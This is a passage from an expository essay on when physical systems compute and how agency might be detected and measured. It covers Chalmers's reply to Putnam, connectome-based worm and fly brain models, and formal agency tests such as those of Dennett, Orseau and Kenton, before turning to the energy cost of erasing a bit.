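Searle made a similar argument about the wall behind him as he lectured. He said that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor Wordstar, so the wall is running Wordstar. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but he thought the deeper problem was that something is a computer only because someone treats its states as zeros and ones, and no physical fact corresponds to that. A carburettor, by contrast, is defined by its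 physical effects, which limit what it can be made of.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the simple definition leaves out what the system would have done in other circumstances. To implement a machine, an object must go from the state labelled A to the state labelled B however it got into A. The rock fails this test because a passing cloud would have kept it from reaching T+1.

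The failure is clearer when the machine has an input. Suppose that pressing a button flips the machine's state, which otherwise stays the same. The machine starts in 0, and someone presses the button at 12:00 and 12:01 but not at 12:02. Its states are then 0, 1, 0, 0, and anyone can label the rock's four temperatures afterwards to match. But if nobody had pressed the button at 12:01, the machine would have stayed in 1, while the rock would still have warmed to T+2, which is labelled 0.

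Chalmers then repaired Putnam's proof, showing that any object with a "clock" and a "dial" implements every machine without inputs, even under the stricter definition. The clock is a part that passes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. The dial is a part with many settings that stays where someone puts it; marks on a rock would be enough. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the spare dial settings account for states that the machine did not visit on this occasion. Chalmers concluded that machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

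Machines with inputs are harder to implement trivially, but it is still possible. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another checks whether each number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, the definition implies that it also implements the second. Chalmers blamed the way computer scientists describe such machines, which treats each state as having no parts.

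Chalmers's remedy was to describe a machine's state as a list of components, with a rule for how each one changes, and to require that each component occupy its own region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of component states, as they do for the cells of the Game of Life. To fake such a machine, a system would need every component to keep a record of all the others. With three components, it would have to triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps, and no real object grows like this. Chalmers admitted that such a system, if it existed, would count as an implementation when it should not, and that he did not know exactly which further condition would exclude it. He also worried that requiring separate regions might be too strict, because ordinary computers move the contents of their memory from place to place.

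His reply defeats the claim that a wall runs Wordstar, and it also weakens Searle's deeper point. Engineers could swap the labels "0" and "1" on a chip's voltages without changing which voltages cause which others. An observer can choose among several true descriptions of a system but cannot make a false one true.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) retreated to the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of a machine's run, meaning the states the machine actually passes through. This still causes trouble for computational theories of experience if experience depends only on what actually happens in a brain, not on what would have happened otherwise. It is much less of a problem for theories of agency, because a policy also covers histories that never occur. One trace of a bacterium's swim therefore does not determine its policy.

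### Computing as a job

On Chalmers's account, everything still computes something, even if it only implements a trivial machine with one state. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini wanted to keep the ordinary distinction between calculators and rocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his mechanistic account restricts computation to mechanisms whose parts have functions, and whose own function is to process something according to rules that do not depend on the physical material. A heart does not compute in this sense because its function is to move blood, whereas the same sum can be done with cogs, valves or transistors.

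Piccinini's account allows for mistakes. If a damaged calculator shows 57 for 7 × 8, it has computed wrongly, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed something else. Anderson and Piccinini have since proposed another condition that excludes the sun-warmed rock without mentioning functions. A physical state must carry no more information about the course of the computation than the computational state it stands for. The rock's temperature carries too much, because it differs between the first "0" and the second.

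Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects that independence from the material has two possible meanings, one that counts too many things as computing and another that excludes the computations brains supposedly perform. Also, if computing is what a mechanism is for, then computation already presupposes something like purpose, so a science of agents can't use it to explain where purpose comes from.

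### A formal answer that needs a believer

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that determines which programs a world runs and doesn't require anyone to choose labels for the world's states. It starts with an agent that is unsure about both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Logic determines the output of every program that halts, but no real agent has worked out all of these outputs.

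Let Γ be the set of all possible ways of assigning outputs to programs, and Φ the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis is a joint belief over pairs in Γ × Φ. It is called "infra-Bayesian" because it can be a set of probability distributions instead of just one, which allows the agent to have no opinion about an output rather than thinking 0 and 1 equally likely.

An operation called the bridge transform then adds a third element to each pair, a set α of output assignments that are indistinguishable given the physical world. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the world in effect contains that output and is running the program. The formal condition is roughly that replacing the true assignment with any other member of α still gives a joint belief that the hypothesis allows.

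Suppose a world contains one lamp, which is red or green, and a single program that outputs 0 or 1. The agent has no opinion about the output, but it believes that the lamp is red with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if the output is 1. The two forecasts overlap by 0.2 on red and by 0.1 on green. Kosoy and Appel prove that this total overlap, 0.3, is the highest probability that the world is not running the program. The overlap would be 0 if the colour always revealed the output, and 1 if the colour did not depend on the output.

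This gives a good answer to Putnam. He has to know what the machine does before he can label the rock's stages, so nobody can learn anything new about the machine from the rock. But the transform can only establish that a world must be running a program, never that it isn't, because a closer look at the small-scale physics might reveal further computations.

All this depends on the agent's ignorance. If the agent already knows the output of 2 + 2, no physical state is compatible with a different output, so the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes. Kosoy draws from this an account of agency in which each hypothesis describes the universe without mentioning an observer, and the agent can locate itself by finding where its own source code is running. Other agents are programs run by the universe that do better than nearly all randomly chosen policies. In that sense they emerge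 from the physical description much as rocks do. But the description that determines which programs are running is itself an agent's belief, so the theory cannot eliminate that agent.

Kosoy still calls the answer objective, in a sense. Once an agent has learned a hypothesis, that fact is part of the physical world, and a second agent that knows the first is rational has to take it into account. She therefore thinks agents in the same universe can probably agree on which programs the universe runs, though proving this remains an open problem. If she is right, the derivation claim needs amending, because determining which agents exist would require a point of view as well as physics.

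The theory implies that an agent can never prefer a world that runs fewer computations, which Kosoy considers the strongest objection to it. A selfish agent must therefore rank its own death as the worst possible outcome, and an agent that cares about the world must rank the destruction of everything it values as the worst. People can easily imagine outcomes worse than these. Every way round this that Kosoy knows of requires accepting something strange, and one of her suggestions is that humans are not perfect physicalists.

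### What a perfect prediction can miss

Even a correct account of which computations a brain performs might not be the explanation we want. Neuroscientists often distinguish three levels of understanding that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio set out. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes them as the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr called these the computational, algorithmic, and implementational levels.

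The bacterium's problem is to reach a higher concentration of sugar. Its procedure is to compare successive readings, and its parts are receptors, proteins and filaments. A small robot could have the same problem and procedure but none of the same parts. A molecule-by-molecule simulation describes the parts completely, but a researcher would still have to work out the problem and the procedure from it.

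In the best-known illustration of what is missing, Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict the path of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But the market would have done the same thing if the broker had used other words or if someone else had placed the order. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett argued, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

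Dennett later connected real patterns with compression. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data piece by piece, even if the shorter description makes some errors. A list of every cell in a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, someone who knows what gliders are can give its position, direction and phase in 18 bits, and can predict its path without computing any other cell. Two observers may pick different patterns in the same data, one accepting more errors in exchange for a shorter description. Dennett did not think this made either pattern unreal.

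The Martians could find the broker's pattern without learning any economics. Their mistake was to run their prediction only once. They would just have to run it again with the words changed, then with a different broker, then with an order for 600 shares, and note which changes affected the market. A simulation can therefore be very useful for finding explanations, as long as someone chooses which changes to try and can state briefly what the results have in common. Chalmers's requirements for an implementation also concern what would have happened otherwise.

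### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording tested this on a processor that engineers already understand. The MOS 6502 and the nearly identical 6507 were used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of one of these chips, photographed the chip and mapped how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours and analysed the simulated chip with standard neuroscience methods.

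The researchers knew that a good answer would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit, and stores the result. It would also explain that the arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this account.

Analysis of the wiring sorted the chip's transistors into groups, including one that mostly stores values, one that mostly inverts signals, and one that controls certain registers. The groups reflect real structure, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how the chip computes.

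Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game, because each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that happens to matter in that game and not in the other two. Such a result could be mistaken for the discovery of a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

The methods based on activity did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light, though the transistors' function isn't directly related to brightness. Pairs of transistors showed weak correlations while the chip as a whole showed strong ones, and activity averaged over regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings. Estimates of influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect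 the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A summary of the whole chip's activity picked out the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which are important but reveal little about the computation.

Jonas and Kording had perfect data, a perfect simulation and unlimited freedom to experiment, but these were not enough to explain the processor. The result is less discouraging for neuroscience than it may seem, partly because playing a game uses nearly every part of a processor at once. They acknowledged that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists also start with guesses about what a circuit is for, and the study used few such guesses. Jonas and Kording still saw some use in the wiring map, since they could not have built the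 simulation without it.

### Brains rebuilt from their wiring

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The map was not enough to predict how the nervous system works. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated individual neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals spread differently from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that reach cells they are not wired to.

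BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, simulates a worm's neurons together with its body and the surrounding fluid. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do. This behaviour was already known, and the modellers had also used recordings of real neural activity to build the model's brain. The simulation shows that their assumptions are enough to produce the zigzag, but other assumptions might produce it too.

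A model of the fruit fly's brain has passed a harder test. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using a map of about 50 million connections and a prediction of which chemical signal each neuron uses. Each model neuron adds up its input, which gradually decays, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. No neuron fires without input. Nearly all the numbers in the model came from earlier measurements, and the only adjustable one was the strength of a single connection.

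Shiu and colleagues first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses per second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100. So the result depends on the fly's particular wiring, not just on the network's size and overall mix of connection strengths.

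Several of the model's successes reproduced what biologists already knew. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them activated MN9. The experiments had shown that five of the ten are necessary for the response, and three of those five were clearly necessary in the model. The model also reproduced the finding that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

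The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's at a simulated 50 pulses per second. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but always guessing "no" would have scored 87 percent, since only 14 types had any effect. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, although it produced five more false alarms when the simulated stimulation rose to 200 pulses per second.

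The model also predicted that activating a poorly understood group of taste neurons, known by their receptor Ir94e, would discourage feeding but not prevent it when a fly tastes strong sugar. The results of experiments with two sugar solutions, one twenty times as concentrated as the other, matched this prediction.

The model's failures are informative because their causes can be traced. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding, so in a real fly it may work by stopping the second neuron from inhibiting the third. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but unimportant in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it uses neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model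 leaves out. When they disabled a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea cells only, the effect was the same as silencing the cells, so the wiring diagram had omitted a kind of communication that matters, as it had in the worm.

Whether the simulation explains feeding depends on how it is used. Running it once shows only that sugar input activates MN9. Shiu and colleagues then activated the responsive neurons one by one and, in separate runs, silenced them one by one. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can each activate MN9 alone. Silencing any one of 14 of these substantially weakens the response. Identifying these 14 neurons in a network of 127,400 comes much closer to an explanation than the full simulation does, because it shows which parts matter and what would happen without them. At Marr's top level, though, biologists identified the problem the circuit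 solves, when a fly should eat, by watching flies.

A model can predict how neurons respond without being given a diagram of their wiring. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained such a model, an artificial neural network, on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. It then predicted the responses of those neurons to kinds of image that it had not seen in training, such as moving dots. In the same year, a team that included the Allen Institute used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. This was an achievement in computing, showing that a simulation of this size can run. The artificial network's predictions have been tested more severely, but its internal parts need not correspond to anything in a mouse, and researchers now have to analyse the network as well as the brain.

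## How to tell which physical systems are agents

The researchers who simulated worms and flies already knew that these animals pursue goals. The measurability claim, that an observer can detect and measure agency, requires a test that works without this knowledge. Researchers have proposed several. Some are based on how a system holds together, some on whether a goal is the best description of what it does, and one on what happens when somebody changes the effects of its actions.

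Five cases show how the tests differ: a rock rolling down a hill, a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a glider crossing an empty Game of Life grid, and a chess program that searches ahead through the legal moves and picks the one that leads to the best position. Most people would not call the rock an agent and would hesitate over the thermostat. A good test may differ from their judgment about the thermostat, but a test that counts the rock as an agent is probably wrong.

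### How a system holds together

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition from which many later authors start. It has three conditions:

- Individuality: the system itself maintains the difference between it and its surroundings, so that an observer does not have to draw the boundary.
- Asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, and they do not merely push it around.
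- Norms: the system regulates this activity by some standard, so that it can do well or badly.

They also require that an agent's activity "contributes to sustaining itself as a consequence". A bacterium meets all the conditions, because it builds its own membrane, drives its own swimming and dies if it fails to find food. A thermostat doesn't, because a factory made its case, a householder set it to 19 degrees, and a freezing room does it no harm. Losing a game doesn't endanger a chess program either. The glider comes closer, because its live cells keep re-creating one another. Randall Beer has analysed how this process produces the glider's boundary and which disturbances the glider can respond to. But as Biehl points out, Beer's analysis leaves out goals, so the glider has individuality at most.

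Researchers have measured something close to "an active source." Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved simulated agents that had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each agent's brain had at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between. For every movement, the researchers identified which sensors and hidden elements had caused it and scored the strength of each cause in bits. Agents that evolved with one sensor instead of two needed more memory, and hidden elements made up a larger share of the immediate causes of their movements. Among agents with two sensors, those with a harder task had more elements involved in the immediate causes of their movements than those with the easy task, but their hidden elements contributed less causal strength. When the researchers traced the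 chain of causes up to 15 steps back, both the one-sensor agents and the harder-task agents differed significantly from the agents with two sensors and the easy task. So a number can express how far an action comes from within, but it depends on how far back one traces the causes. The method also does not find agents by itself, because the researchers already knew which elements made up the agent.

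Requiring self-maintenance excludes every machine built so far, however well it pursues a goal. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) drops this requirement. It defines an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model when it next interacts with them. The system must also have at least two variables that affect one another. Modelling can be as simple as sorting inputs into categories. A thermostat counts as an agent because it sorts temperatures into two categories and acts on the result, and the bacterium and the chess program count too.

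Unfortunately, a single electron might also qualify as an agent, since it could sort its interactions by position and spin. Barzegar and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but insist that having parts is not enough and that many physical systems don't qualify. Yet if an electron can qualify, it is hard to see what excludes a rock, whose temperature and motion also record past events and affect later ones. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how it is described. They count an atom as a possible agent if a theory treats it as a collection of particles, but not if the theory treats it as a single unit.

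These definitions start from a system that someone has already picked out. Biehl's thesis tries to find the systems first. Its idea is that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. To measure this, one divides the pattern into parts and compares the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

score = log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

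The pattern's final score is the lowest score from any division. Suppose two cells are each live half the time, and are live together 40 per cent of the time. The pattern "both live" then scores log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. If the cells were independent, the pattern would score zero.

Biehl's measure identifies entities as patterns that extend through time, so a moving glider in a cellular automaton can be one entity. Methods that pick out shapes at each moment and then match them up often fail when two gliders collide, because nothing determines which glider came out. The calculation is not feasible for large systems, and Biehl carried it out only for worlds with two variables. Soap bubbles and rocks are entities by this measure just as bacteria are, so it can only suggest candidates for agents. An agent must also perceive, act and have goals, and Biehl's thesis defines perception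 and action but not goals.

### Whether a goal is the best description

Daniel Dennett approached agency through prediction, distinguishing three stances an observer can take toward a system. In the physical stance, the observer predicts the system from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer relies on what the system was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as rational, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, something is an agent if an observer can predict it well from the intentional stance and the other stances would be less useful.

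Nobody can follow the millions of instructions inside a chess program, but a chess player can predict that it will recapture if its queen is taken. Newton's laws predict the path and speed of a rock rolling downhill, while saying that the rock "wants to reach the bottom" predicts neither. For a thermostat, which Dennett called the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, "it switches the heating on below 19 degrees" and "it wants the room at 19 degrees" are about equally short and predict its behaviour about equally well.

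Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A "device" is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. If both kinds start out equally likely, then

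P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all the agents considered, and M_d is the same average over all the devices.

Suppose a system makes 20 moves, each to the left or the right. A target is on the left for ten moves and on the right for ten, and every move goes towards it. An agent that wants to reach the target and errs 10 per cent of the time would do this with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. A device that tosses a fair coin would do it with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The odds in favour of the agent are about 127,000 to 1. If the agent hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, and its prior odds are therefore multiplied by 2^(−10), the odds are still about 125 to 1.

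These odds are high partly because the coin is a weak alternative to the agent. A device with the rule "move to the side where the target is" and a 10 per cent failure rate would also produce the record with probability 0.12, and further moves could never distinguish it from the agent. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues allow for such devices. They average over every error rate for the agent and every response rate to each input for the device. Applied to the same 20 moves, they give 1/21 for the agent and 1/11 × 1/11 for the device, so the odds fall to less than 6 to 1. They still slightly favour the agent because it has one unknown rate to fit, while the device has two, one for each side.

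The advantage of describing a system as an agent rather than a device grows with the number of different inputs it responds to. A thermostat has only two inputs that matter, so it stays on the borderline. For a chess player, a table listing a response to every position would be astronomically longer than the description "it wants to win". Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights.

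The method was tested on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation compared two explanations of the triangle's movement. A device chose each move based on the kind of square in front and the previous move, while an agent tried to reach a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. It also strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because a device was unlikely to reach such an awkward place even by an inefficient route.

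On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Treating the triangle as a device explained this far better than treating it as any agent with one fixed goal, but far worse than treating it as an agent that occasionally changes its goal. The verdict on the same path therefore changed when the observers considered more kinds of agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

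### Reading beliefs from physical states

An observer who can see inside a system has more evidence than its behaviour alone. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when a machine's internal states can count as beliefs. Their machine has a set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state. An interpretation map assigns each state a belief, which is a probability distribution over something hidden from the machine. The interpretation also includes a model of how the hidden thing produces the inputs. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and the input.

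One example is a machine that stores only n, the number of heads it has received minus the number of tails. Suppose the inputs come from one of two coins, the first landing heads two times in three and the second one time in three, and that state n stands for odds of 2^n to 1 in favour of the first coin. Heads are twice as likely with the first coin, so Bayes' rule doubles the odds after a head. The machine moves from n to n + 1, which also stands for doubled odds. Similarly, a tail halves the odds and lowers n by one, so the interpretation is consistent.

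The same machine could also be interpreted as comparing a coin that lands heads three times in four with one that lands heads one time in four, with n standing for odds of 3^n to 1. Nothing in the machine's dynamics favours one interpretation over the other, although its designer's intentions or its evolution might. The inputs may not come from coins at all, in which case the machine's beliefs are consistent but wrong.

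*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) compares this approach to work on when a physical system computes. Interpretation maps are harder to make up than the labels Putnam gave a rock, because a map has to fit every state and every input, while Putnam labelled a single sequence of states after it had happened. Observers therefore have some choice of interpretation, but a limited one, as the John Templeton Foundation says in its description of a project on these maps.

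The requirement may even be too strict. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing hidden to learn. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states can have a more interesting one only if some changes of state are impossible. Random molecular motion may make almost any change inside a bacterium possible, though very unlikely. If so, the bacterium has no beliefs under this definition, though a definition that allowed approximate reasoning might give it some.

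A machine can have beliefs without having goals, so beliefs alone do not make it an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022) added goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which actions influence a hidden state and some outcomes earn rewards. A system solves the problem if it has consistent beliefs about the hidden state and always takes the best action given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo call the system together with the problem an agent. They require only that this description be consistent with the physics, whereas Dennett asks whether it predicts better than physics does.

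A thermostat passes the test if we interpret its state after a cold reading as a belief that the room is cold, and assume a reward for heating a cold room. But a rock also passes, because anything it does is optimal if every outcome is rewarded equally. The definition is also too strict for the chess program, which would count as trying to win only if it never made a mistake. The test needs to exclude empty goals like the rock's and tolerate errors. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continue the work on attributing goals and beliefs in this way.

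### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, provided that it could learn of the change. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and someone who only watches might credit it with the goal of stopping the water. They suggest testing this by widening the pipe. The rock would stay as it is, whereas a person who wanted to stop the water would look for a bigger rock.

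The main example is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, and lets it practise. A mouse that wants cheese will start aiming left, because it will usually slip to the right.

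Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into an algorithm and proved that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One assumption is that every agent always does what is best for its goal, even after the experimenter's changes, which real animals don't always do. The algorithm also wrongly counts a human and a robot as one agent if they share the same goal.

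To test the thermostat, someone replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room falls below 19 degrees, the thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it running as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt, so on this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a thermostat that switches on above 19 degrees. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a program that has finished learning, whose fixed policy usually fails the test but passes when considered together with its training. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

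Whether something passes the test also depends on what counts as the system. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass, although the plumber does all the adapting. Likewise, if an experimenter made swimming on after a rise in sugar always lead to less sugar, a single bacterium would probably keep to its old rule, but a population might evolve a new one over many generations. If the chess program is given new rules for how the knight moves, its search will choose different moves without anyone redesigning it. A network that chooses moves directly from the board position, without search, would need retraining.

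### The five cases compared

The table applies each test to each case. Some verdicts, such as those on the bacterium in the first row and the thermostat in the last, come from the published works. The others follow from the definitions with varying certainty.

| Test | Rock | Thermostat | Bacterium | Glider | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | No | No | Yes | Individuality at most | No |
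| Barzegar and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Biehl (candidates only) | Candidate | Candidate | Candidate | Candidate | Unclear |
| Dennett | No | Borderline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | No | Borderline | Probably close | No | Yes |
| Biehl and Virgo | Only with an empty goal | Yes | Doubtful, because of noise | Only with an empty goal | Only if it never errs |
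| Kenton and colleagues | No | Only with its designer | Probably only with its evolution | No | Yes, if it can learn the new rules |

The rock has no meaningful goal under any of the tests, and the glider scores only slightly better. The tests give different results for the thermostat, the bacterium and the chess program because they detect different abilities. A bacterium maintains itself but hardly learns, while a chess program copes with new rules but does nothing to keep itself running. Materials scientists have a similar problem with hardness, since a scratch test and a dent test can rank two materials differently, though they can still measure both properties. But anyone who proposes a general law about agents will have to specify which of these abilities it concerns.

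### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the difficulty goes deeper than a choice between definitions. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and his co-authors, but treat the pursuit of goals and the ability to adapt as separate conditions, which makes four. They then argue that an observer has to make a choice before checking any of them:

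- The boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr described a person using a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A boundary can also be a Markov blanket, a statistical notion that the free energy principle relies on.
- The source of action. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not the source of its fall, but a bird is the source of its wingbeats. Kenton and colleagues' method of identifying sources depends on which variables the researcher includes.
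- The goal. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A further principle has to separate meaningful goals from these.
- Adaptation. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, which may count as adapting. But it always responds to the same input in the same way, so one may equally say that it never adapts.

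Abel and colleagues call these four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that no one can measure agency without one. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work.

The number of agents that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds in a system can depend on which variables the researcher chooses. In a common design for learning programs, one part, the critic, predicts rewards, and another, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals if the researcher includes variables for both parts, but only one if the researcher uses coarser variables. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

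However, the argument shows less than its conclusion suggests. Abel and colleagues claim that for some systems two plausible choices of variables imply different sources of action, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. This does not show that every system is an agent in some reasonable frames and not in others. An agent must meet all four conditions, so a rock that fails one of them in every reasonable frame is not an agent in any of those frames.

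Agency could still be measurable even if it always depended on the choice of reference frame, as velocity does. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train moving at 30 metres per second, the passenger's velocity relative to the track is 31 metres per second. Velocity is measurable because everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Physicists can also convert the answer from one frame to another, in this case by adding 30. Some quantities, such as the passenger's acceleration, are the same in both frames.

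The formal tests of agency give definite answers once observers agree on a frame. For the formula of Orseau and colleagues, they must agree on the devices, the agents and their starting probabilities. For the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues, they must agree on the variables and the experiments. The system's own behaviour or structure then determines the result, which is the same for every observer. In this respect agency is unlike the value of a banknote, which changes when people change what they do with it.

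Converting between frames is harder, though two observers who differ only in how likely they thought agents were at the start can do it easily. The ten-bit penalty, for instance, divides the odds by 1,024 whatever the system did. Kenton and colleagues also explain that if a researcher leaves out the variable an agent cares about, the algorithm labels that variable's direct causes as the goal instead. But when an observer starts to consider agents that change their goals, no simple rule gives the new odds, and the observer has to recalculate them from the record. Few properties are known to be the same in every frame. One is whether a machine has any non-trivial interpretation, which depends only on the machine's dynamics.

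Agency also differs from velocity in a way that supports the claim that it can be measured. The train and the track are equally good frames for physics, but some frames for agency are better than others. Crediting a rock with the goal of convincing people that it is a rock predicts nothing, whereas crediting a chess program with the goal of winning predicts many of its moves. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet they also suggest that researchers might select frames by how well they predict or explain. If that works, the choice will depend partly on the system, not only on the observer.

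An observer can still measure agency, but only relative to a stated frame. The two verdicts on the thermostat, for example, are compatible because one is about the thermostat alone and the other is about the thermostat with its designers. But until researchers have general rules for converting between frames, two laboratories can compare their measurements only if they used the same frame.

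## What sensing, remembering and acting cost in energy

However an observer identifies agents, they have to sense their surroundings and act on them, and most also keep some record of what they have sensed. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy these activities require. This part of the subject most resembles ordinary physics, because two laboratories can measure that energy in joules and compare their results without agreeing on which systems are agents.

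### The price of a bit

Consider a memory that stores one bit as a particle in the left or right half of a box. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left half, wherever it was before. If both halves were equally likely, two possible states become one, and the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, they do so by taking in heat:

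Q ≥ kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this bound in 1961. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) gives the general form: any process that lowers a system's entropy by n bits must release at least n times this much heat.

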